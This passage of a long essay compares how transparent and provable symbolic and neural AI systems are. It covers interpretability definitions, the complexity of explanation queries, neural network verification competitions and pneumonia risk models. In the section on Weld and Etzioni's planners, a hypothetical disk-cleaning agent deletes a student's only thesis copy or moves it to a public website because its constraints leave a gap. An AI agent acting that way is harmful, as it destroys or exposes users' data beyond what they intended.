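Muehlhauser raised versions of this view when he questioned the common opinion he was summarising for MIRI. As mentioned earlier, he questioned whether logic would keep its advantage at 100,000 rules. He pointed out that people can at least ask a belief network how likely something is, but can't always get an answer from a logic-based system.

Holmes, for example, can ask for the probability of a burglary given any combination of phone calls and news, and the network can always provide one. By contrast, a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic may run forever without proving either a sentence or its negation. However, exact probabilities can take impractically long to compute in a large network with many connections, and people can ask only about things the network has variables for.

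Muehlhauser also doubted that the labels "logic-based" and "belief network" predict transparency at all, because people can use either method to write down a probabilistic model of the world. In a footnote, he added that a belief network with hundreds of nodes that don't correspond to intuitive concepts may be no clearer than a large neural network. Holmes's network is easy to follow largely because its nodes represent familiar events, such as a burglary.

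If this is right, the move from logic to probability reduced transparency only slightly and even let people ask new questions. Most of the loss came later, with neural networks and their unnamed inner units.

### Transparent in which sense

Lipton argues that a claim about interpretability means little until someone defines the term. He proposes three definitions: simulatability (a person can work through the whole model), decomposability (each part has an intuitive meaning), and algorithmic transparency (people understand how the training method behaves). None of the three refers to logic or probability.

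Simulatability can depend on the size of the whole model or on the number of steps in a single decision. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has about a million endpoints. Nobody could take in the whole tree, but a clerk could follow one applicant through it in a few minutes. The tree's transparency therefore depends on whether the reader is checking one decision or the entire policy.

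Whether a model is decomposable depends on its inputs. To perform as well as a neural network, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs, and the weight on such an input no longer has a plain meaning. Lipton encountered this problem with clinical records, where linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability. Neural networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs, at least, are understandable.

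Linear models have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency. People can prove that training a linear model will converge to a single solution, even on data they haven't seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton remarks that humans fail all three of his tests for transparency.

A reader can misunderstand a variable even when its name is familiar. Lipton repeats the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Those patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, but the model didn't contain that explanation, just as MYCIN didn't contain the reason for its tetracycline rule. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive.

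Researchers who compare models still use Lipton's categories. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by all three and limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees to keep them simulatable. So even a decision tree, a standard example of a readable model, counts as simulatable only up to a certain size.

### How hard a model is to question

Lipton's tests depend a good deal on judgement. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) instead looked for a provable comparison in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They treated an explanation as the answer to a question about a decision, and proved how much computation each question requires for different types of model.

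Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a salary, 3 for a clean credit record, 2 for owning a house and 1 for insuring it, and lends to anyone with at least 6 points. The researchers' questions then look like this:

- *Minimum change*: could changing at most k answers reverse the decision? An applicant with only an insured house has 3 points. A salary would make it 7, so one change is enough.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: do some k or fewer answers settle the decision, whatever the others are? For an applicant with all four items, the salary and clean record already give 7 points, so two answers are enough.
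- *Checking a sufficient reason*: does one particular set of answers settle the decision? A salary and a house do, with exactly 6 points.
- *Counting completions*: if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a loan? With a salary, it is six out of eight.

The researchers compared three types of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart of questions whose branches may rejoin, and decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single weighted sum compared with a threshold, like the lender's points. The third type is a neural network with inner layers.

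| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problem that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve that fast in the worst case. The answer to an NP-complete problem is hard to find but quick to check, while for a coNP-complete problem a counterexample is quick to check. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and that #P-complete ones, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

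The table supports part of the usual ranking. Decision diagrams are easier to question than neural networks in every row, and perceptrons are easier in every row but the last. Even there, a computer can quickly find a good approximate count for a perceptron but not for a neural network. The results don't settle whether trees or weighted sums are clearer, because each does better on a different question. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) adds questions of the form "would the bank have refused me even if I had owned a house?" and again finds them harder to answer for neural networks than for the other two.

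The difference arises because a computer can rank the answers in a weighted sum by how far changing each one would move the total, and start with the one that would move it most. In a neural network, the effect of one answer depends on the others. Barceló and colleagues show that single units can act as "and", "or" and "not", so a network can reproduce any formula built from those words. A fast method for querying any network would therefore solve every puzzle that can be stated in this simple logic.

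It follows that a lender's policy written as an unrestricted logical formula would be just as hard to question as a neural network. Decision diagrams are easier because they are a restricted way of writing logic. The builders of PROSE, AT&T's configuration program, made a similar trade-off when they left "or" and general "not" out of its language. A plain weighted sum, the simplest statistical model, is easier to question than unrestricted logic in three of the four rows.

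These are worst-case results about computers, so questions about a particular network may be much easier to answer than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have measured human understanding. But the results count against the idea that only size matters. A computer can check a sufficient reason in a very large decision tree but may be unable to check one in a much smaller neural network. Depth also matters. For networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, the minimum-change question is harder with 36 layers than with 6, if one further unproved assumption holds.

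A simple model can also lose its advantage if it relies on a complicated one. Some combinations of answers never occur, such as insuring a house without owning one, and a good explanation should ignore them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers using a neural network to decide which combinations are realistic. Answering questions about a decision diagram or a perceptron then becomes as hard as answering them about the neural network.

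### Tests that make no difference

Decision trees come closest, of all learned models, to the rules that critics want back. Each path from the first question to a decision is an if-then rule, and people usually take the path as the explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that taking the path as the explanation can mislead.

Suppose a second lender grants a loan to anyone who has a salary and a clean record, or who owns a house and has insured it. A tree for this policy asks about the salary first, and has seven paths. A dash means that the tree doesn't ask:

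| Path | Salary | Clean record | House | Insured | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Lend |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | – | Refuse |
| 5 | No | – | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| 6 | No | – | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 7 | No | – | No | – | Refuse |

Bea has a salary, a poor credit record and an insured house. She follows path 2, so her explanation has four conditions, one of which is her poor record. Each of the four paths that end in refusal requires either that the applicant has no house or that the house is uninsured, so none of them can apply to Bea while she has an insured house, whatever her salary and record. If we drop the insurance condition, path 3 becomes possible, and if we drop the house, path 4 does. The house and its insurance are therefore together a sufficient reason from which neither can be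 removed, and her salary and record are irrelevant.

Even when every question in a decision tree is needed to classify all applicants correctly, the path to a particular decision can include unnecessary conditions, because the tree must check them in some order even if the policy has none. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proved that this redundancy is unavoidable for some policies. If a lender refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs, every accurate tree has a path that checks all ten and refuses the applicant because of the last, although that sign alone is enough to explain the refusal.

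Irrelevant conditions are common in practice. In the 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one irrelevant condition. Two years later, they examined trees that other researchers had published as optimal and sparse, which means as small as possible for their accuracy. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in those trees had irrelevant conditions.

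The path still accurately records what the program did, so the tree is traceable. But Bea might reasonably conclude that her credit record affected the decision. In medicine, Izza and colleagues point out, unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

Removing the irrelevant conditions fixes the fault, and took well under a second per tree in most of the 2020 experiments. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is the NP-complete problem in the earlier table, but finding one with nothing left to remove is easy. So decision trees keep a real advantage over neural networks, although people need a computer to benefit fully from it.

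### Whether people do better with a model they can see

Muehlhauser was still unsure how much of a system's transparency comes from its user interface. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear interface. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a related question by changing how they presented a model while keeping its predictions the same.

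The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

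People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's estimate, which was far too high. If visible weights help people to catch mistakes, they should have helped here:

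| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | None found |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Harmful without the warning, none found with it |

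The researchers suspect that people overlooked the strange layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. People who could predict the model's output well may also have fixed on its inflated figure before making their own estimate. Those who saw a black box often assumed, wrongly, that it would account for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number. People were worst at guessing the model's predictions when they saw the eight-input version with visible weights, which gave them the most information.

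These participants were members of the public doing a short paid task with one kind of model, and a bank's auditor would have more training and more time. The test's design is also evidence for readable models. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue it, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The same weights helped the people who studied the model in advance but hindered those who used it case by case, which fits the claim that transparency depends on what a person is trying to do.

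There is little other evidence of this kind. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks, and reported that experiments with human subjects were scarce. In the first experiment in *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people judged solutions to combinatorial problems, and their preferences about which were interpretable were significantly linked to complexity. That supports the emphasis on size, but preferring a solution doesn't show that a person can find a mistake in it.

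### Who is to blame for the size

Critics can accept almost all of this and still blame the change of method. If learned models work well only when they are too big to read, then adopting them meant giving up transparency, even if they are opaque because of their size and not because they are statistical.

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives an example that supports this view. The task is to predict household income from a survey of 4,000 people with 15,000 variables. A single small decision tree is easy to read and accounts for 28% of the variation in income among people not in its training data. A combination of 500 trees accounts for 55%, but each tree can have 64 paths, so a full explanation can require 32,000 rules.

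The example also supports the third view, because the model contains no neural network and all 32,000 of its rules are if-then rules. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone writing that many rules about household income by hand. Writing rules by hand kept systems small, or at least made their growth as slow and expensive as Cyc's. Training removes that limit, since adding another tree takes only a little more computing.

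Lipton worries that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match human abilities on complex tasks, and that doctors' trust in a transparent model may come at the expense of their patients' health. This concern holds only if accuracy requires an unreadable model, and Rudin disputes that it does.

The critics have a better argument that doesn't depend on size. Even in the tiny loan network described earlier, unit B matched no banking concept. The third view treats meaningful variables as one of the main sources of transparency, so on that view a neural network of any size can lack transparency. The critics' objection is then to letting training choose the variables, which applies to unit B but not to a belief network whose designer named every node.

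## What was proved about symbolic systems and what can be proved about neural networks

People can prove things about a neural network even if its inner units match no human concept, as the small loan network showed. Even when a rule base is readable, somebody still has to choose a property and prove that it holds. So whether AI gave up provable behaviour depends on what people actually proved about symbolic systems and how much they can now prove about networks.

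### Gaps in rules and limits on plans

In the early 1980s Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe wrote a checker for the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy. The checker grouped together the rules that set the same quantity, such as the dose of a drug. For each group, it listed every combination of the conditions in those rules and looked up which rules matched. Here are three invented rules:

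- R1: If white cells and platelets are both normal, give the full dose.
- R2: If platelets are low, give half the dose.
- R3: If white cells and platelets are both low, give nothing.

| White cells | Platelets | Matching rules | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | R1 | None |
| Normal | Low | R2 | None |
| Low | Normal | None | Missing rule |
| Low | Low | R2 and R3 | Conflict |

If the checker finds no faults in a group, every combination of the group's conditions leads to exactly one answer. A program can establish this without any medical knowledge, but without that knowledge it would pass rules that prescribed ten times the right dose in every row. The checker also assumed that every combination needs a rule, so a doctor had to decide which gaps were mistakes and which were combinations that never occur.

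In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to rule out harmful actions instead of faulty rules. They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They added a constraint called dont-disturb(C), which means that if C is true at the start, no step of the plan may make it false. Armando Tacchella, who works on verification at the University of Genoa, told Muehlhauser in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* that their "call to arms" made AI researchers more concerned about releasing autonomous agents.

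Suppose someone asks a software agent to free some disk space and gives it the constraint dont-disturb(Stored(f) ∨ BackedUp(f)), where ∨ means "or" and f is any file. The quickest plan is to delete a large file that is the only copy of a student's thesis. Deleting it would leave both halves of the condition false, so the planner cannot simply include that step. It can choose another file or back up the thesis before deleting it. If neither is possible, the agent must leave the disk full, because these constraints override its goals. Weld and Etzioni also had a weaker constraint, restore(C), which tells the agent to restore C afterwards unless that conflicts with the goal.

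No plan that the planner accepts will break a dont-disturb constraint, provided that the agent starts with complete and correct information and nothing else changes the world. If a colleague wiped the backup drive last night, the agent will delete the thesis, and its plan will still have been valid. Somebody also has to think of every condition worth protecting. An agent with only the constraint above could free space by moving the thesis to a public website.

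### A deadlock in space

The Remote Agent is a better test of the record because it was a large symbolic system used on a real mission. In May 1999 it controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. It made plans, carried them out, and diagnosed faults by reasoning over a model of the spacecraft.

Before the flight, a NASA team used SPIN to examine the part of the program that managed its many simultaneous tasks. SPIN is a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a finite model can reach. Tasks used locks to reserve the spacecraft settings they depended on. The team checked, for example, whether a task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task relying on a setting stops if that setting changes unexpectedly.

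SPIN found five errors. According to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. It is easy to see why. Two tasks with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and an error may appear in only a few of these. One typical error goes like this:

1. Task A checks whether a signal has arrived and finds none.
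2. Task B sends the signal.
3. Task A goes to sleep until a signal arrives.

Task A has missed the signal, so it keeps waiting. If task B is waiting for task A to reply, neither can ever continue, which is called a deadlock. Putting steps 1 and 3 in a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt, prevents this.

The Remote Agent deadlocked during its 1999 flight, some 96 million kilometres from Earth. *Model Checking Programs* reports that the cause was a missing critical section, an error that SPIN had already found once. Programmers had later introduced the same error into a sibling module that the earlier analysis did not cover.

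This is strong evidence that model checking finds faults that matter, but weaker evidence for logic-based AI. The errors were programming slips in how tasks took turns, which can also occur in a word processor or a telephone exchange. Finding them did not depend on the Remote Agent's knowledge being in a readable form, and the results did not cover whether its plans or diagnoses were good. The team also had to simplify the program and translate it by hand from Lisp into SPIN's language. A clean result would have been a proof about the translation, and would have applied to the actual program only if the translators had left out nothing important.

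### What an agent will try to do

Logic-based AI deserves more of the credit for the verification work of Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues. They verify "rational agents", programs whose beliefs, goals and plans programmers write down explicitly. For example, an agent might have a plan to ask a convoy's leader for permission if it wants to join and believes that there is a gap. The researchers began by translating agents from AgentSpeak, a logic-based language, into forms that SPIN, or a similar checker for Java programs, could explore. They wrote the properties to be checked in a logic with symbols for believing and intending.

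In work on convoys of self-driving vehicles, one property researchers checked was that a vehicle never starts to join a convoy unless it believes the leader has agreed. The model checker runs the agent controlling the vehicle on every combination of messages and sensor readings that the researchers' model of its surroundings allows, and follows every choice the agent could make. If the property holds in every resulting run, the agent's program satisfies it.

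The proof does not cover whether the leader really agreed or whether the steering works. Fisher and Dennis argue that nobody can prove an autonomous vehicle will never do harm, because the world is too unpredictable, but that people can prove it will never *choose* an action it believes to be harmful. Courts judge human drivers partly on the same distinction.

This seems to be the critics' best case. The property concerns the agent's decisions, not just its scheduling, and people can state it only because the program has identifiable beliefs. A trained network that drove the car directly would contain no item meaning "the leader has agreed" that the property could refer to.

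### Between the model and the world

Each of these proofs concerns a formal description that leaves out part of the world. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that this is true of every proof about a program. A program works with a model of some part of the world, such as a set of blood counts or radar echoes. Logicians have good theories of how a program relates to its model and to a specification written in the same terms, but Smith argued that nobody has a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. He therefore thought it misleading to call a program "correct" when it only agrees with its specification.

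His example was an American early-warning station in Greenland, where the radar system indicated a large missile attack from the Soviet Union in October 1960. The radar was picking up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification did not account for the moon either.

The proof about the drug dispenser did not protect the penicillin patient, in the same way, because no clause connected amoxicillin to penicillin. But a pharmacist can notice a missing clause and add it. In the 1993 paper that MIRI quotes, Fox thought that much of the problem was more fundamental. The designer of a closed system can in principle know everything that affects its performance, but all real systems are more or less open, so events occur that nobody predicted. Even with a perfect specification, a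 program runs properly only if its surroundings allow it, and in practice data gets corrupted, users make mistakes, and a new version of one program stops working with an old version of another. Fox also found the methods slow and difficult, and perhaps practical only for relatively modest applications.

The history of ordinary software supports his point about cost. CICS, a transaction-processing system, is often cited as a major success for formal methods, but they had been applied to only about a tenth of it, according to a 1995 article by Bowen and Hinchey that MIRI quotes.

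Still, people have verified compilers, operating system kernels and parts of flight control systems. A compiler translates programs into machine code, so its specification is fairly easy to state. The machine code must do what the original program does. Both are already formal, so the gap between model and world is much narrower for a compiler than for a radar station, whichever method the station's designers use.

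### Bounding the output of two units

The property researchers most often try to prove about neural networks is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's decision. A network is robust at input x₀ with radius ε if it makes the same decision for every input x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i.

The loan network can illustrate this. Ana has missed no payments and her debts are 0.6 of her income. For an applicant with no missed payment and debt ratio d, the network computes

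A = 2.0d − 0.6, B = 1.5d − 0.2, output = 1.4A − 0.8B − 0.2

and refuses the loan if the output is above zero. (Either unit would pass on zero if its sum were negative, but that doesn't happen near 0.6.) Suppose the bank may have misjudged Ana's ratio by up to 0.01. Could the error have decided her case?

Interval arithmetic settles this by replacing each number with a range. If d lies between 0.59 and 0.61, then A lies between 0.58 and 0.62 and B lies between 0.685 and 0.715. The output is lowest when A is at its lowest and B at its highest, which gives 1.4 × 0.58 − 0.8 × 0.715 − 0.2 = 0.04. This is above zero, so the bank refuses Ana for every d in that range.

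With an error of up to 0.03, the method runs into trouble:

| Debt ratio | Unit A | Unit B | Output lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.685 to 0.715 | 0.04 and 0.12 |
| 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.655 to 0.745 | −0.04 and 0.20 |

The second row allows an output below zero, which would mean a loan. But an output of −0.04 requires A to be at its lowest while B is at its highest, which can't happen because both rise with debt. Tacchella calls such a result a *spurious* counterexample, one that comes from the rough calculation and not from the network. In one of the earlier papers on verifying trained networks, he and Luca Pulina dealt with such results by repeating the calculation more finely. If we cut the range from 0.57 to 0.63 into three equal parts, the lowest outputs are 0.008, 0.04 and 0.072, all above zero, so the decision is robust.

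Another way is to track how the units depend on the input. Substituting the formulas for A and B into the output gives 1.6d − 0.88, whose lowest value in the range is 0.032. The best current tools combine both ideas. They carry linear formulas like these through the layers and, where the formulas are too loose, divide the problem into cases.

If the bank could be wrong by 0.06, the property really is false, because at a ratio of 0.54 the output is −0.016 and Ana gets her loan. Tacchella points out that such counterexamples show designers where the network fails, so they can collect more data there. When Muehlhauser asked whether the method made the network more transparent, Tacchella answered that it gives no insight into which neuron implements which rule.

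### From days to seconds

The proof for Ana was short because both units stayed on. In general, a unit that passes on positive sums and blocks negative ones can be on or off, and each combination of on and off units gives a different formula. Three hundred such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that avoids deciding whether a unit is on or off until it has to. They tried it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One of the ten properties they checked is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is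 within a certain range, straight ahead and approaching.

A pilot would recognise that requirement, and it covers every situation that fits the description, not just those near a recorded example. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Proofs about neural networks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of just under two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of the cases.

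In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before. A set enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it, so the increase partly reflects their choices, but it does suggest that more of them thought harder problems were worth attempting.

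### Bigger networks, smaller claims

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Each property concerns one photograph and requires that the network's label stay the same when certain pixels change slightly. Some allow only one pixel to change, and others allow all of the roughly 150,000 input values to change. The proofs are computationally impressive, but they cover only slightly altered versions of a few photographs.

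Ladner and colleagues describe much stronger properties for much smaller networks. In one set of problems, which concerns controllers for simple machines, the tools have to show that from any state the network classes as safe, the machine's next state will also be safe. This has to hold across the machine's whole range of states, so it is close to the kind of guarantee the critics want. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and take at most six numbers as input.

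In another set, the tools check whether a controller would steadily bring a small drone back under control. The network has 275 parameters, some of which make up a second neural network that simulates how the drone moves. Even a perfect proof therefore depends on how accurate that simulation is.

Where the input is an image, the permitted changes can be tiny. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera may move by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such network classifies 84% of a standard set of small images correctly, and provably stays correct on 66% when each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%.

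Language is harder still, because nobody has a natural measure of a small change to a sentence. In one set of problems, people ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. The researchers reword each question in various ways, use a language model to convert every version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The tools then check whether a classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the same answer for every point in the box. Across this and a similar set of medical questions, the tools proved 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662. Both figures are hard to interpret, because a point in the box may correspond to no possible sentence, and a rewording the researchers didn't try may lie outside it. The proofs also don't cover the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

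Verification tools are only beginning to handle transformers, the type of network behind current language models. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties for the competition's two image transformers, which have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Ladner and colleagues cannot confirm this and warn that the set may fail to expose unsound tools, because the people who set these problems had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's results on other problems.

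Verification tools can themselves make mistakes. The organisers penalised 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, and one from the winner for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second with no penalties. The organisers hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

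The tools' proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If an output is very close to the boundary between two decisions, rounding can change the decision. So these proofs, like SPIN's proofs about translated Lisp, are about a model that differs slightly from the program that runs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to a proof about an actual language model. It tests whether small changes to the internal numbers that GPT-2 uses to represent a short text could change the model's choice of next word. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters; the language model DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,000 times larger. For changes up to the size the paper highlights, the method certified 40% of the texts. But the certificates depend on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified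 54% of the texts but some certificates were false, while at 2.0 the researchers found no false ones. The bound is plausible and was carefully tested, but it has not been proved.

### The two records side by side

| System | Property | Size | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN's rules | Every combination of conditions has one answer | One group of rules at a time | Each rule gives the right advice |
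| Weld and Etzioni's planner | No plan makes a protected condition false | A list of actions and constraints | The agent knows everything relevant and nothing else changes the world |
| Remote Agent | Tasks release their locks, and stop when a setting they need changes | A simplified model of one part of the program | The hand translation is faithful |
| Convoy agent | It joins only if it believes the leader agreed | One agent's program | Its beliefs are true and its controls work |
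| ACAS Xu networks | The advice is acceptable in certain situations | 13,000 parameters each | The sensors are right and rounding does no harm |
| Small controllers | A safe state always leads to another safe state | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | The equations for the machine are accurate |
| VGG16 | Slight changes to a photograph leave its label the same | 138 million parameters, 18 cases | The original label was right |

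The symbolic results in the table are more modest than one would expect from the critics' argument. None covers a whole system, and the Remote Agent work mainly produced a list of errors. The results for ACAS Xu and the small controllers compare well with any of the symbolic ones. Four examples can't represent everything people verified, and researchers have put far more computing power into the networks. But it would take better examples than these to support the claim that AI once had proofs of safe behaviour for systems of useful size.

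The method affects how much computation a proof takes and how much it can cover. The drug dispenser's proof needed only the two clauses that lead to a release, however many others the program had. A network verifier generally has to account for all the weights, because training does not guarantee that any of them are irrelevant, and it has to start again after retraining. Symbolic systems keep their advantage where the rules are simple and mostly independent, but they lose much of it once they contain many interacting tasks, because the number of states that a model checker must explore also grows very rapidly.

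### Nobody's definition of a pedestrian

Proving a property also requires stating it precisely. The ACAS Xu neural networks take in distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can use these quantities to define "straight ahead and approaching". Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, because a pedestrian may be carrying a ladder, sitting in a wheelchair or mostly hidden behind a van. Without a definition, nobody can state "the car detects every pedestrian" in a form that a verifier could use.

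Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem. A person labels one photograph, and the property requires only that the network gives similar photographs the same label, so nobody has to define "pedestrian".

A logic-based vision system would have had the same difficulty. Its designers could have written Pedestrian(x) in a rule and proved that the car brakes whenever the program derives it, but they would still have needed a way to get from the camera image to the symbol. The same problem arises with "harmful". Weld and Etzioni could use logic to enforce a list of protected conditions, but somebody else would have to write the list.

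Tasks like these lack a specification because of their nature, not because AI abandoned logic. AI moved from problems that people could define, such as configuring computers, to problems that they could only illustrate with examples, and learning from examples made the new problems tractable. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list specification alongside scale as a severe obstacle to verifying large models directly. They note that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, whereas a network works with pixels and internal numbers. They argue that even a verified property of a network is useful in practice only if somebody connects it to what the whole system must do.

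The change of method did remove explicit beliefs. In the convoy agent, "the leader has agreed" is an item that a person can find and a proof can depend on. A designer could write a similar agent that brakes whenever it believes a pedestrian is ahead, and prove that it always does so. In a modern car, though, that belief would come from a neural network. Zheng and colleagues recommend that such a network supply not only the label "pedestrian" but also the evidence for it, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which people can rely on it.

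## Whether a transparent system could have done the same work

Some critics believe that AI could have stayed transparent. They say that funders rewarded whatever scored best on shared tests, companies profited from models that outsiders couldn't read, and universities taught little besides these models, so nobody found out how well readable methods could have worked. Others hold that no readable system, however well funded, could have recognised faces or translated novels. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that programs with built-in human knowledge tend to do well at first and then lose to general methods that take advantage of growing computing power.

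The answer may depend on the task. A hospital record already consists of named items such as age and temperature, but a sound recording does not.

### Which pneumonia patients can stay at home

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. They tried several kinds of model, including neural networks, logistic regression and a program that learned if-then rules from patient records. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a physician to work out on paper.

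Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others, about 11% of whom had died. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died. The researchers also varied the share of patients selected, and the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other over the whole range examined.

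A difference of one percentage point is less reassuring than it sounds when the error rates are so low. In repeated trials at the 30% level, an average of 0.9% of the patients chosen by the neural network had died, compared with 1.5% for a method that looked up similar past patients. But the models differed far more in size than in accuracy. The network had about 600 weights and the rule sets averaged 204 rules, while one logistic regression model used nine findings and ten numbers.

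In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), Cooper, Abraham and colleagues used a different set of patients and a broader outcome, which included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. They trained their models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a dire outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

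| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural networks with a new training method | 0.863 |
| Neural networks with standard training | 0.854 |
| 35 learned rules | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression with only 800 training patients | 0.829 |

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, but the table suggests that a readable model could come much closer to the network than that. The 35 rules came within 0.012 of the best network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression did worse with all the data than with half of it, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that this was because of how they chose its variables.

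### The rule about asthma

On one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner produced HasAsthma(x) → LowerRisk(x). Lipton's example of a misleading pattern comes from this rule. Patients with asthma died less often only because doctors treated them more aggressively, usually sending them straight to intensive care.

Caruana and colleagues report that the team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers could have fixed this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that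 by changing one weight.

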